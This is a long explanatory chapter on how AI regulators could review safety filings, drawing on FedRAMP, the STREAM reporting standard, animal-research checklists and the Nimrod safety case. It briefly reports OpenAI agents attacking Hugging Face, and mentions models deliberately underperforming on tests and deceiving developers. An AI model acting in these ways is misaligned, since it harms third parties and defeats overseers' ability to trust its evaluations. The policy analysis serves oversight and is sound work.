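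FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, which covers the first pilot, shows that a package full of data can still take a long time to review. FedRAMP had expected fewer applicants, and the government shutdown that autumn delayed the remaining reviews. FedRAMP had also let companies choose their own format, and while some submissions were excellent, others were "terribly confusing". Software that can read two companies' files may still be unable to compare them if they are structured differently.

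FedRAMP (2026) lists what saved reviewers time in the second pilot. Reviews went faster when submissions shared a consistent structure, when the company briefly explained what each piece of evidence was for, and when it said exactly what result would count as a failure. It also helped when the assessor had read the company's programs and put comments beside the company's own results. Prompt access to the submission made a noticeable difference too.

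Several of these help human readers. Reviewers still had to follow the explanations, weigh the assessor's comments and look at whatever the company hadn't automated. Assessors said they weren't sure how deeply they were supposed to test.

FedRAMP began taking applications for Class C, the closest match to the old moderate level, on August 31, 2026. Nine weeks later it announced the first full Class C approval, for the AI search company Perplexity. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that seven services had Class A, a new entry level. ChatGPT and about a dozen other services held Class C approvals from the pilot. No service yet had full approval at Class B, which replaces the old low level, or Class D, which replaces the high one. FedRAMP plans to stop accepting new submissions under the old process on June 11, 2027, according to MeriTalk.

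The new format may be much cheaper for companies. Teuscher, who led several pilot submissions, reported that the work took one or two full-time engineers, with help from AI tools and evidence from earlier audits. But Teuscher had worked for a company that sells compliance software, and the pilot attracted companies that were keen on automation. Eight full approvals are too few to show whether 20x reviews take less staff time, and far too few to show whether they catch more flaws.

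### Assessors who work for the applicant

In both processes, the applicant hires and pays the outside assessors. GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data, went through the old process, and ProPublica's investigation of it described how badly this arrangement can fail.

Microsoft's GCC High cloud service came to FedRAMP for review in April 2020. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved through the service and where Microsoft encrypted it. More than three years later, they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions but still didn't have the diagrams. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. A new director restarted it in 2024, and a second team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the service that December but warned agencies about unknown risks. The reviewers thought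 a refusal would disrupt the work of several agencies that were already using it.

According to a former reviewer, two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Coalfire declined to comment. GSA said professional auditors have no inherent conflict of interest when the company they assess pays them, and that assessors should put such problems in their formal findings. That is good advice, but an assessor who follows it may lose a client. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on criticism confidentially, which suggests it knew the official reports could be too favorable.

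Microsoft said it had supplied comprehensive documentation. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, blamed the lack of a standard for the diagrams. This defense is only partly convincing, because FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template showing the detail it wanted, and reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams. Still, a published standard would have made the dispute much shorter.

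The reviewers didn't have the diagrams they needed, so more reviewer-hours wouldn't have solved the problem. FedRAMP could have made the diagrams part of its completeness check and refused the application in 2020, before the service spread. AI regulators have even less time to refuse an incomplete submission. In the EU, a model may already be on sale when its report arrives, so a missing core document should have an immediate consequence.

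It isn't clear that FedRAMP 20x would have done better with Microsoft's GCC High. Automated checks could confirm that each listed server encrypts its data, but they would not detect a server missing from the list. Schellman notes that the new rules no longer explicitly require even a diagram of the system's boundary. The FAA's engineers had a similar problem with Boeing's scattered documents on MCAS.

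### Which AI safety evidence could be data

FedRAMP's experience suggests that an AI company can usefully submit evidence as data if a program can collect it from the company's systems and someone can specify in advance which results would be a problem. Some AI evidence easily meets both conditions.

| Evidence | Could it be data? | What a reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Whether a change to the model matters |
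| Evaluation logs | Yes | Whether the test measures the danger |
| Safeguard settings | Yes | Whether the safeguard stops a skilled attacker |
| Incident counts | Yes, with a fixed definition | Whether the company's monitoring finds most incidents |
| Threat model, meaning who could cause harm and how | No | Whether it leaves out a plausible attack |
| Decision that the risk is acceptable | No | Whether the reasons are good enough |

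The model version may be the best place to start. A company can calculate a short code from the model's files that changes whenever the files do. If every evaluation log includes the code of the version tested, software can check whether it matches the code of the version on sale. A mismatch could be harmless, but the company should have to explain it. Without the codes, a reviewer might spend hours working out which tests apply to which version.

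Evaluation logs also suit this format, and STREAM already suggests what to report about each test. With the full logs, the EU's AI Office could draw its own random samples of transcripts.

An AI company could report what share of requests its safety filter checks, much as a cloud provider reports its logins. That figure wouldn't show how often the filter misses a dangerous request, because a miss, unlike a login, usually leaves no record. To learn how often this happens, the company has to try to get dangerous requests past its own filter and report the results.

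An automated report of OpenAI's settings might similarly have listed the agents that attacked Hugging Face as isolated. A program that regularly tried to pass a message from one agent to another would have been better evidence.

If a company's incident count rises from five to 20, its models may have become more dangerous, or it may have started looking harder for incidents. The form should therefore also include a question about what share of the models' activity the company monitors.

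Continuous data also creates work. In an invented example, a dozen developers each send 40 daily readings on each of five models, or 2,400 readings a day. If 1% of them set off a false alarm and each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, the regulator spends eight hours on false alarms every day of the year, which would take about two full-time reviewers. A small office should probably set alarms for only a few readings, such as a safeguard being off, and have companies keep the rest until it asks for them.

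Threat models and decisions about acceptable risk have to stay as prose. A company could paste them into a data file, but software would then check only that the field wasn't empty. A current AI model could compare the text with other companies' threat models and suggest missing attacks, though a person would still have to decide which were plausible.

Reviewers could still use data to know when to reread a written argument. If Anthropic's filing on Haiku 5.5 linked its conclusion about novel weapons to the three stronger models' results, software could alert an official as soon as Anthropic revised any of those results. The official would then know which paragraph to reconsider without searching the whole system card.

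## STREAM: a template for reporting dangerous-capability tests

A log of a dangerous-capability evaluation needs more explanation than a log of secure logins. It is nearly useless until the reader knows what the test was for, who graded the answers and what score would have worried the company. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard way of reporting this information. STREAM stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports".

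STREAM's eight authors included people from METR, Stanford, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank GovAI. They consulted 23 outside experts, some at AI companies. Version 1 covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

### The 28 criteria

| Category | Criteria | A question it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What score would show that the model lacks a dangerous ability? |
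| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and did anyone check it? |
| Elicitation, meaning how the company drew out the model's abilities | 3 | Which safeguards were on during the test? |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain is the score? |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How did human experts do? |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What result would have changed the conclusion? |

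No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. Three apply only if people graded the answers, and three only if an AI model did. Which baseline criteria apply depends on whether the company tested any humans. At most 23 criteria apply to one test, or 20 if it is multiple choice and needs no grader.

For each criterion, a scorer awards one point for full credit, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing for less. For example, a company that gives a margin of error for its test score meets the minimum, but for full credit it must also say how many times it ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

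STREAM is also meant to make box-ticking difficult. It uses specific questions instead of vague ones like those in the training-data template, which OpenAI filled in uninformatively. For example, if a form asks whether someone independent reviewed the answer key, the company has to say yes or no.

Only information in the report itself counts. If a benchmark's designers published expert scores elsewhere, the company still has to repeat them in its report. This takes a sentence or two, and it means no reader has to search for the scores.

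### The form, and details too sensitive to publish

STREAM comes with an optional three-page form. One part, which the company fills in once, covers the threats it considered, the model versions it tested and its overall conclusions. The company fills in the other part for each test. Much of the form consists of half-written sentences that the company completes by choosing an option, such as whether the tested version "was / was not" identical to the released one. This makes it hard to answer vaguely, and a clerk or a program can confirm that the company made a choice.

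Some details could help someone build a weapon or get past a safeguard. STREAM lets a company leave these out without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the report. Readers then know that an outsider has seen the missing material. This could move the work of reading the details from a regulator with no biologists to an institute that has some, though it wouldn't reduce the total work.

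### One invented entry

Suppose a company tests whether its new model can work out why virology experiments failed. Everything in this table is made up.

| Part of the form | What the company writes | What a reviewer can largely rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The test concerns a novice trying to grow a known virus. Before running it, the company told the UK's AI Security Institute that a score under 40% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. One typical question appears with the virus's name removed. | A threshold chosen after the results came in, or a test of textbook facts |
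| Construction and grading | The model answered all 300 short-answer questions. Two virologists wrote the answer key and two others checked it. An AI model graded the answers and closely matched human experts on a random tenth of them. | A low score caused by a faulty key, a harsh grader or a selection of unusually hard questions |
| Elicitation | The company tested the final model without its safeguards and gave it web search. The model refused two questions. | A low score caused by refusals or by testing a weaker version |
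| Performance | The average over ten runs was 34%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 39%. The best run scored 41%. | An average that fell below 40% by luck |
| Baseline | Twelve virologists averaged 45%. They had internet access and earned bonuses for high scores. Each answered only questions in their own specialty. | A comparison with unqualified or unmotivated people |
| Interpretation | The model is below the company's danger threshold. Scores above 40% here and on a second test would have changed that. The safety team had four days to consider the results, and one of its six members disagreed. | A conclusion that no result could have changed |

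A reviewer could read this entry in a few minutes and have good questions to ask. The best run scored above 40%, and the company hasn't said whether its threshold applies to the average or the best run. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the best run can matter more for dangerous abilities, because one harmful answer may be enough.

The experts answered only questions in their own specialties, which probably raised their average. On the full test they might have scored close to the model's 34%. The company also mentions a disagreement without explaining it, which earns only half a point under STREAM. The reviewer should ask what the sixth team member thought.

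### The first scores

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* All three had helped write STREAM. The companies had published their reports before STREAM came out, so they could not have followed it. The models are long out of date, and the scores are mainly useful for showing what companies tend to leave out.

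Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one test in the reports, and eight of those 16 were fully met by at least one test. No single test met nearly that many. In the o3 report, one test met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria and another met 8 of 22. Tests in the Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23, and those in the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They left out information a reviewer would need, including a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have led the company to a different conclusion. For example, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Showing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out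 would have helped them judge.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was better but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had, which made the model look better than it was.

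### Two scores of 59%

The same virology test caused a different problem in the o3 report. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test requires a model to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio later recommended a version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and used it to test both of OpenAI's models.

| Version of the test | o1 | o3 | Improvement |
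|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one right answer | 59% | 59% | None |
| Identify every correct answer | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than its predecessor. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the practical ceiling of the easier version. Ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key can keep scores well below 100%, which could explain a ceiling as low as 59%.

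Guessing also works more often on the easier version. A model that guesses at random on a five-option question will be right 20% of the time if exactly one option is correct, but only about 3% of the time if any combination could be correct, because there are then 31 possible answers.

OpenAI did nothing improper, since it stated which version it had used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation. But a reader would have needed to know a lot about the test to see why the version mattered. STREAM now requires companies to say when they depart from a test designer's recommended method and to explain why. In the same report, OpenAI had already done this well for another test, which it had made harder.

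### The labor of scoring

For most tests, two analysts separately checked every applicable criterion and noted the passages that supported each judgment. Only one analyst did this first pass on the Gemini report because time ran short. All three authors then met to review the results, settling most disagreements by discussion and a few by majority vote. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment. They found some judgments unavoidably subjective, despite the detailed scoring rules.

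By a rough estimate, this would take a regulator about 28 staff hours for a system card with six chemical and biological benchmarks. Up to 18 criteria apply to each benchmark, and the five on interpretation apply once to the whole report, for a total of up to 113 judgments. The estimate assumes that two analysts each spend five minutes on every judgment and that three people then meet for three hours.

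The hypothetical regulator at the start of this reference had 30 hours for a short review. Reviewing one chapter of the card would take nearly all of that time, and would show how well the company had described its tests but not whether the model was safe. The company should therefore complete the form itself and submit it with page numbers. An official could then find the blanks in an hour and spend the remaining time on the answers.

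### What companies disclosed in 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for any 2026 system card. Version 1 still appears to be current, and it isn't clear that any developer has formally adopted it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a newer scoring. The institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, compared what nine companies had disclosed about their flagship models by June 3. It used its own indicators and mostly recorded which topics each company covered, whereas STREAM grades each description.

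| Model | Disclosures about chemical and biological tests |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Numbers of questions, scores from groups of 12 and 19 experts with PhDs, and thresholds set in advance |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | Five kinds of test, including attempts by 11 experts to get dangerous help, and use of versions without safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Conclusions for this model, with many details in a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro |
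| Meta's Muse Spark | "High risk" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them, plus comparisons with other models |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Benchmark scores and human baselines, but no overall risk level |
| DeepSeek V4, GLM 5, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 | No details |

The largest gap is between the five companies that described their tests and the four that didn't. A completeness check would find that gap in minutes, without STREAM's 28 criteria. STREAM is more useful for comparing the five that described their tests. Under STREAM, Google would get no credit for details that appear only in the report on the earlier model, and a reviewer would have to work out which of them still applied.

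Some of the testing in the table falls outside version 1 of STREAM, which doesn't yet grade red-teaming. The 11 experts who tested Opus 4.7 were red-teaming, meaning they deliberately tried to get dangerous help from the model. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up around 80% of Google DeepMind's biological tests but only about 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. A STREAM score would therefore cover most of Google DeepMind's evidence but less than half of Anthropic's.

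Version 1 also offers only preliminary advice on uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. These trials come closer to measuring the real danger than a quiz does. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies described such a trial for its current model, though Anthropic had run them for the previous version of Opus. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomized trial since GPT-5.

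### EvalCards and other formats

STREAM has several rivals, two of them with confusingly similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short card that lists each test with its score, scoring method and type of prompt. The card also has space for safety tests and outside risk assessments. The paper includes sample cards for three models, filled in from public documents. For Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0, every safety field reads "N.A.", which an official would notice immediately.

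A completed field can still omit important details. The card for the third model, a version of OLMo 2, gives a safety score of 80.6, averaged over six sets of questions. The developer hadn't published the separate results, so the model could have done badly on one set without the card showing it. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested whether the format is useful.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead describes software that collects published results and flags what is missing, so it doesn't depend on companies filling in a new form. The software covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results, mostly from ordinary tests of ability. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

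Independent confirmation was also rare, as 98.2% of model-test pairs had a result from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. EvalEval, the research coalition behind the project, advises policymakers to treat a company's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact".

Software like this could save an understaffed regulator some searching, but someone would first have to connect it to the confidential filings. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a different format, which records the context of an audit, including its assumptions and limitations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks for much the same basics as STREAM, such as the purpose of a test, the version tested and the uncertainty of the result.

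STREAM seems the best of these to build on for dangerous capabilities, because it requires the company to state which threat it has in mind and what score would matter. Regulators would benefit more from agreeing on one format than from finding the perfect one. Williams's *MDAR Framework Aims to Standardize Reporting in Life Sciences* describes the surplus of reporting guidelines that biologists already have.

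### Good reports on bad tests

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A company could earn full marks for a badly flawed evaluation if it described the flaws well enough for outsiders to spot them. They warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

A company could describe an outdated test perfectly and learn almost nothing from it. RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators can no longer learn much about the latest models from many tasks in biology benchmarks, and that recent gains showed up mainly in the harder tasks. The company's description would still help a careful reviewer, who might notice that three older models had scored about the same.

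STREAM also lets a company without a human baseline compare its model with a more capable one. McCaslin and colleagues recognize that this could hide a gradual rise in danger. The risk resembles predicate creep in medical devices.

A form also cannot establish that the answers are true. The random transcripts that the EU Code requires would help a reviewer check them, as would asking to see the expert graders' marks.

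### Checklists in animal research

Researchers have tested whether a required checklist improves reporting, though not for AI. The ARRIVE guidelines list what scientists should report about experiments on animals. Hair and colleagues (2019) ran a randomized trial at the journal *PLOS ONE* with 1,689 submitted manuscripts. The journal asked for a completed ARRIVE checklist for about half of them and handled the rest as usual.

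No accepted paper in either group met every item. Full compliance was hard because the scorers had divided the guidelines into 108 questions, but the individual items hardly improved either. The only clear gain was in the share of papers that described the animals' housing and care, which rose from 52% to 74%.

The Nature journals got a better result with a 2013 policy under which authors had to complete a checklist and editors checked the answers. The NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019) compared papers from before and after the policy on four items that help prevent biased results: randomization, blinding, the choice of sample size and the exclusion of animals. The share of animal studies that covered all four wherever they applied rose from zero to about 16%. Similar papers in other journals barely changed.

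The most likely reason for the difference is that editors at the Nature journals checked the answers and could hold up publication until they were satisfied. In the *PLOS ONE* trial, authors could hand in the form without improving the paper. Concentrating on a few important items may also have helped.

This comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, because nobody assigned papers to the Nature policy at random. The two percentages also measure different things, and covering four items is much easier than answering 108 questions. Even with editors checking, about five in six papers fell short.

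An AI regulator that only requires the STREAM form should therefore expect little from it. The regulator would probably do better to check four items for every test and return the report if any were missing. Good candidates are the sample question, the account of how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, the score that would have changed the conclusion, and the comparison with human experts. At ten minutes an item, checking six tests would take four hours.

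## Safety cases: written arguments and the Nimrod crash

A safety case mainly explains why a company's test results make a model safe enough to release, which the STREAM form doesn't require. British regulators have asked for safety cases for decades, and a very poor one, for a military aircraft called the Nimrod, is unusually well documented.

### The parts of a safety case

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, explains the structure in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. The simplified example below is for an aircraft with a bay where fuel pipes run close to a hot air duct.

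| Part | What the company writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The conclusion it wants the regulator to accept | The aircraft is safe for long patrols |
| Sub-claims | Smaller claims that together support the top one | A fuel fire in this bay is very unlikely |
| Argument | Why the evidence supports the claim | A fire needs fuel and heat, leaks are rare, and the duct is insulated |
| Evidence | Test results, records and analyses | Maintenance records of fuel leaks |
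| Assumptions | What must be true for the argument to work | Crews use the duct only to start the engines |

Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose work the manual draws on, observed that companies often neglect the argument, handing over a pile of evidence and leaving the reader to work out what it proves. The evidence for a complicated system can be vast, so reviewers usually start with a safety case report, a short summary with references to the rest.

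### Piper Alpha and the move away from fixed rules

Until 1974, British safety law mostly required companies to take specific precautions. Officials wrote the rules industry by industry, usually after an accident, and lacked the resources to keep up with new technology. A 1974 law instead set general goals and let companies choose how to meet them. Nuclear sites had needed safety cases since 1965.

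In July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, wanted operators to take charge of safety on their platforms and to use the safety case to convince themselves, as well as the regulator, that the platform was safe. Safety cases became compulsory for offshore platforms in 1992.

This approach is attractive to a small regulator, which no longer has to write a rule for every machine. But the regulator needs people who can find the flaws in an argument, and Kelly warned that regimes tend to have plenty of people who can write safety cases and too few who can challenge them.

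### What the Nimrod's safety case got wrong

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On September 2, 2006, one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling, run back along the fuselage and seeped into a bay containing a very hot air duct. The crew couldn't reach the bay to fight the fire.

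The danger came from three design changes. The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot air system for extra air conditioning in about 1979, and installed permanent refueling equipment in about 1989. A safety case, which the military began requiring for its aircraft in 2002, was the best chance to notice how these changes combined. The Nimrod's safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the official inquiry. The safety case was finished in 2005 and contained serious errors about the bay.

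| According to the safety case | In reality |
|---|---|
| The bay had a system to detect and put out fires | It had neither |
| Crews used the hot duct only to start the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the duct had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | There were about 30 leaks a year in 1988, and one every two weeks by 2006 |

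A mechanic who worked on Nimrods could probably have corrected most of this table in one conversation. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The people who wrote it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the job as paperwork.

### Two signatures and no careful reader

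BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence handled the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's summary of what each organization did.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard involving the hot duct, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

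QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the key meeting and approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge, and it also signed off without reading the reports carefully, during what Haddon-Cave described as a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable".

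A completeness check at the handover would have caught the problem, since a clerk with no engineering training could have counted the open hazards and sent the documents back. Once the team had entered a rating for H73, the documents would have passed the same check, and someone had to ask what the rating was based on to find the problem.

The ministry's several apparent layers of protection were not independent. Suppose three reviewers each miss a given flaw 20% of the time. If they work separately, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the second and third trust the first, the chance stays at 20%. From 2028, a large AI developer's safety claims in Illinois will pass through the developer, an outside auditor and state officials. Officials could ask the auditor which test results it examined itself and which it accepted from the company, then spend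 their own time checking the ones it accepted.

### What the inquiry blamed

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash. It criticized all three organizations and named individuals in each. It also blamed years of upheaval at the Ministry of Defence, where officials were trying to cut support costs by 20% in five years and safety had become a lower priority.

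BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is partly fair, because most of the wreckage disappeared and only a probable source of the fuel can be identified. But it is a weak defense of the safety case, which was wrong wherever the fuel came from because it described fire protection that didn't exist.

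Haddon-Cave found many of the same faults in other military safety cases. Consultants, some of whom had never seen the equipment, wrote long, repetitive documents, partly to justify their invoices. The documents gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the right process, but not whether the conclusions were correct.

The inquiry recommended keeping safety cases but making them succinct, proportionate and easy to understand. Each aircraft would have a single document backed by one list of risks, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would play a major role in writing it. The inquiry also wanted the military to write these documents itself instead of paying industry to do it, and to call them "risk cases" to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety.

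Most of this would suit AI filings. The engineers who trained and tested a model should write its safety case, because a law firm or compliance department could easily make a mistake like the one about the duct in the Nimrod safety case. Having the government write safety cases wouldn't work, though. The British military operates its own aircraft, but an AI regulator doesn't run the models and has too few staff even to read about them.

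Better advice alone didn't solve the problem. Years after the inquiry, the Military Aviation Authority acknowledged in its manual that safety cases were still too often collections of evidence with no argument connecting them. The new name didn't last either, as the manual's title shows.

### Arguing for safety and arguing against it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is the basic idea of a safety case. In the slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she points out that anyone can construct an argument that a system is safe, whether it is or not. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to make that argument will look for evidence that supports it and interpret ambiguous results in its favor. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety.

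The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case fit this description well, because they were sure the aircraft was safe before they started. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, mainly blamed the people who produced the safety case so badly and the cuts that distracted them. Leveson therefore goes too far in stating that the inquiry put primary responsibility for the crash on the use of safety cases, which Haddon-Cave still called "invaluable" in 2017.

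Even people who work on safety cases take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some criticisms of safety cases but accept that this risk is credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without confirmation bias.

The bias may also spread to the regulator, if officials start to think like the company whose argument they are reading. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, if so, the engineers who approve civil aircraft parts didn't suffer badly from it. That example has looked less reassuring since the 737 MAX crashes. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on the same list, had seen no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety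 cases, but this was one person's impression.

Leveson prefers to start from the accident and search for every way the system could cause it, including ways in which every part works as designed. This approach would have suited the Nimrod, because it's quite possible that nothing on the aircraft broke. In Leveson's example, such a search found so many ways for a missile defense system to launch by accident that its deployment and testing stopped for six months.

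A regulator can get some of the same benefit without giving up safety cases by requiring somebody to argue that the system is dangerous. An early proposal for AI safety cases suggested that regulators review a separate argument of this kind, which it called a "risk case". Before reading the company's argument, one official could spend a day or two listing the ways the model could cause a disaster. The company would then have to answer each point in writing.

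This should help with one-sided reasoning, but an official who has to play the critic in every review may start doing it mechanically. A critic who works only from the company's documents also can't detect a false factual claim. Nobody could have learned from the Nimrod's safety case that the bay had no fire protection; someone had to look at the aircraft. The equivalent for an AI model is to test it.

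### Little evidence about accidents

Leveson also complains in her slides that there is "almost no evidence" that safety cases work. This seems right. Nuclear power, railways and offshore oil have used them for decades, but that doesn't show that these industries have had fewer accidents than they would have had under detailed rules. Major accidents are rare, and a law that applies to every offshore platform at once leaves no similar group to compare them with.

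Habli and colleagues reply that most other safety activities have not been shown to be effective or worth their cost either. That is a fair reason not to single out safety cases for criticism, but it gives an AI regulator no reason to adopt them.

Attempts to measure how much confidence a safety argument deserves haven't done much better. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors usually offer an example with a plausible answer rather than an experiment.

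A regulator could at least test whether safety cases help its reviewers. It could plant ten flaws in an old set of AI test results and write up the results both as an ordinary report and as a safety case. Twenty reviewers, ten for each version, would have ten hours each to find the flaws. The experiment would take 200 hours of reviewing, less than the 300 hours assumed earlier for one full review. It would show whether safety cases make mistakes easier to find, though not whether they prevent accidents.

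### A template for showing that a model can't help hackers

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) detailed what one part of an AI safety case could look like. The template's top claim is that releasing a model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, because the model isn't capable enough to add much to the danger. They called this an inability argument and chose it because it is the simplest kind.

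They first divided cyberattacks into familiar and new kinds. For the familiar ones, the company describes who might attack, what they might target and how. It concentrates on the easiest attacks, on the theory that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In the worked example, a person with some technical knowledge but no hacking expertise wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

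| Claim | Support the company could offer | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring after release, and plans to revise the safety case or take the model offline | Harm happens too fast, or the company doesn't want to withdraw a product |
| The company has chosen the right familiar attacks | Outside research and expert review | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
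| The model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | Low scores on hacking exercises | The company picks exercises that the model does badly on |
| The passing scores match real skill levels | Trials with people at each level, and expert estimates | People in a study don't behave like real attackers |
| The testers got the model's best performance | Extra training, added tools and an independent review of the transcripts | A hostile government has better training data |
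| The model didn't hold back on purpose | Extra training on the same tasks | The training fails to bring out a hidden ability |

The last column is the most useful for a reviewer with little time. It lists possible failures, which Goemans and colleagues call "defeaters" and want companies to write down. An official could start there and ask what the company had done about each one. For the third row, for example, the official could ask who chose the exercises and whether they dropped any after seeing the scores.

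Three claims in the template are assumptions with no evidence. One is true by definition, since every attack is either familiar or new. The other two are that the company has considered everything relevant to its choice of exercises and every important reason a score might be misleadingly low. Goemans and colleagues admit that showing completeness may be the central difficulty for AI safety cases.

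They also treat each claim as either true or false, which can obscure how small doubts about individual claims add up to a larger doubt about the conclusion. If a reviewer were 95% sure of each of the six claims in the table, and the claims were independent, the chance that all six were true would be about 74%.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a leading developer could hardly make the top claim, that its best model is incapable of serious hacking. It would instead have to argue that its safeguards prevent the harm or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. A reviewer would find either argument harder to check than a low test score.

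The attack also fell outside the risks that the template works through in detail, all of which involve a person using a model. Goemans and colleagues left models that act on their own for later research. This was reasonable in 2024, but a company that filled in the template faithfully two years later could have missed the danger.

### The 2026 critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They mainly object that most AI proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, argue that a plane is safe because they made careful decisions from the first design onward, and they use test results as only one part of the evidence.

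The Hugging Face attack supports this criticism, because a safety case written for a release decision would have come too late for OpenAI's unreleased model.

Feakins and colleagues also object that, for new kinds of attack, the template offers evidence but no argument. A company's plan to monitor its model shows that the company intends to react to an attack, but not that it would react in time, and the template itself lists slow reaction as a way the claim could fail. An official should ask the company to supply the missing step, for example by reporting how quickly it detected and stopped misuse in a drill.

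Their own example covers weapons-related abilities and models that deceive their developers. For each danger, the company shows what it did during development, at release and afterwards. The outline is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it on a real model either, and it would make the document longer. To follow both this advice and Haddon-Cave's, a company would need a short safety case report that points to the development records, which officials could request as needed.

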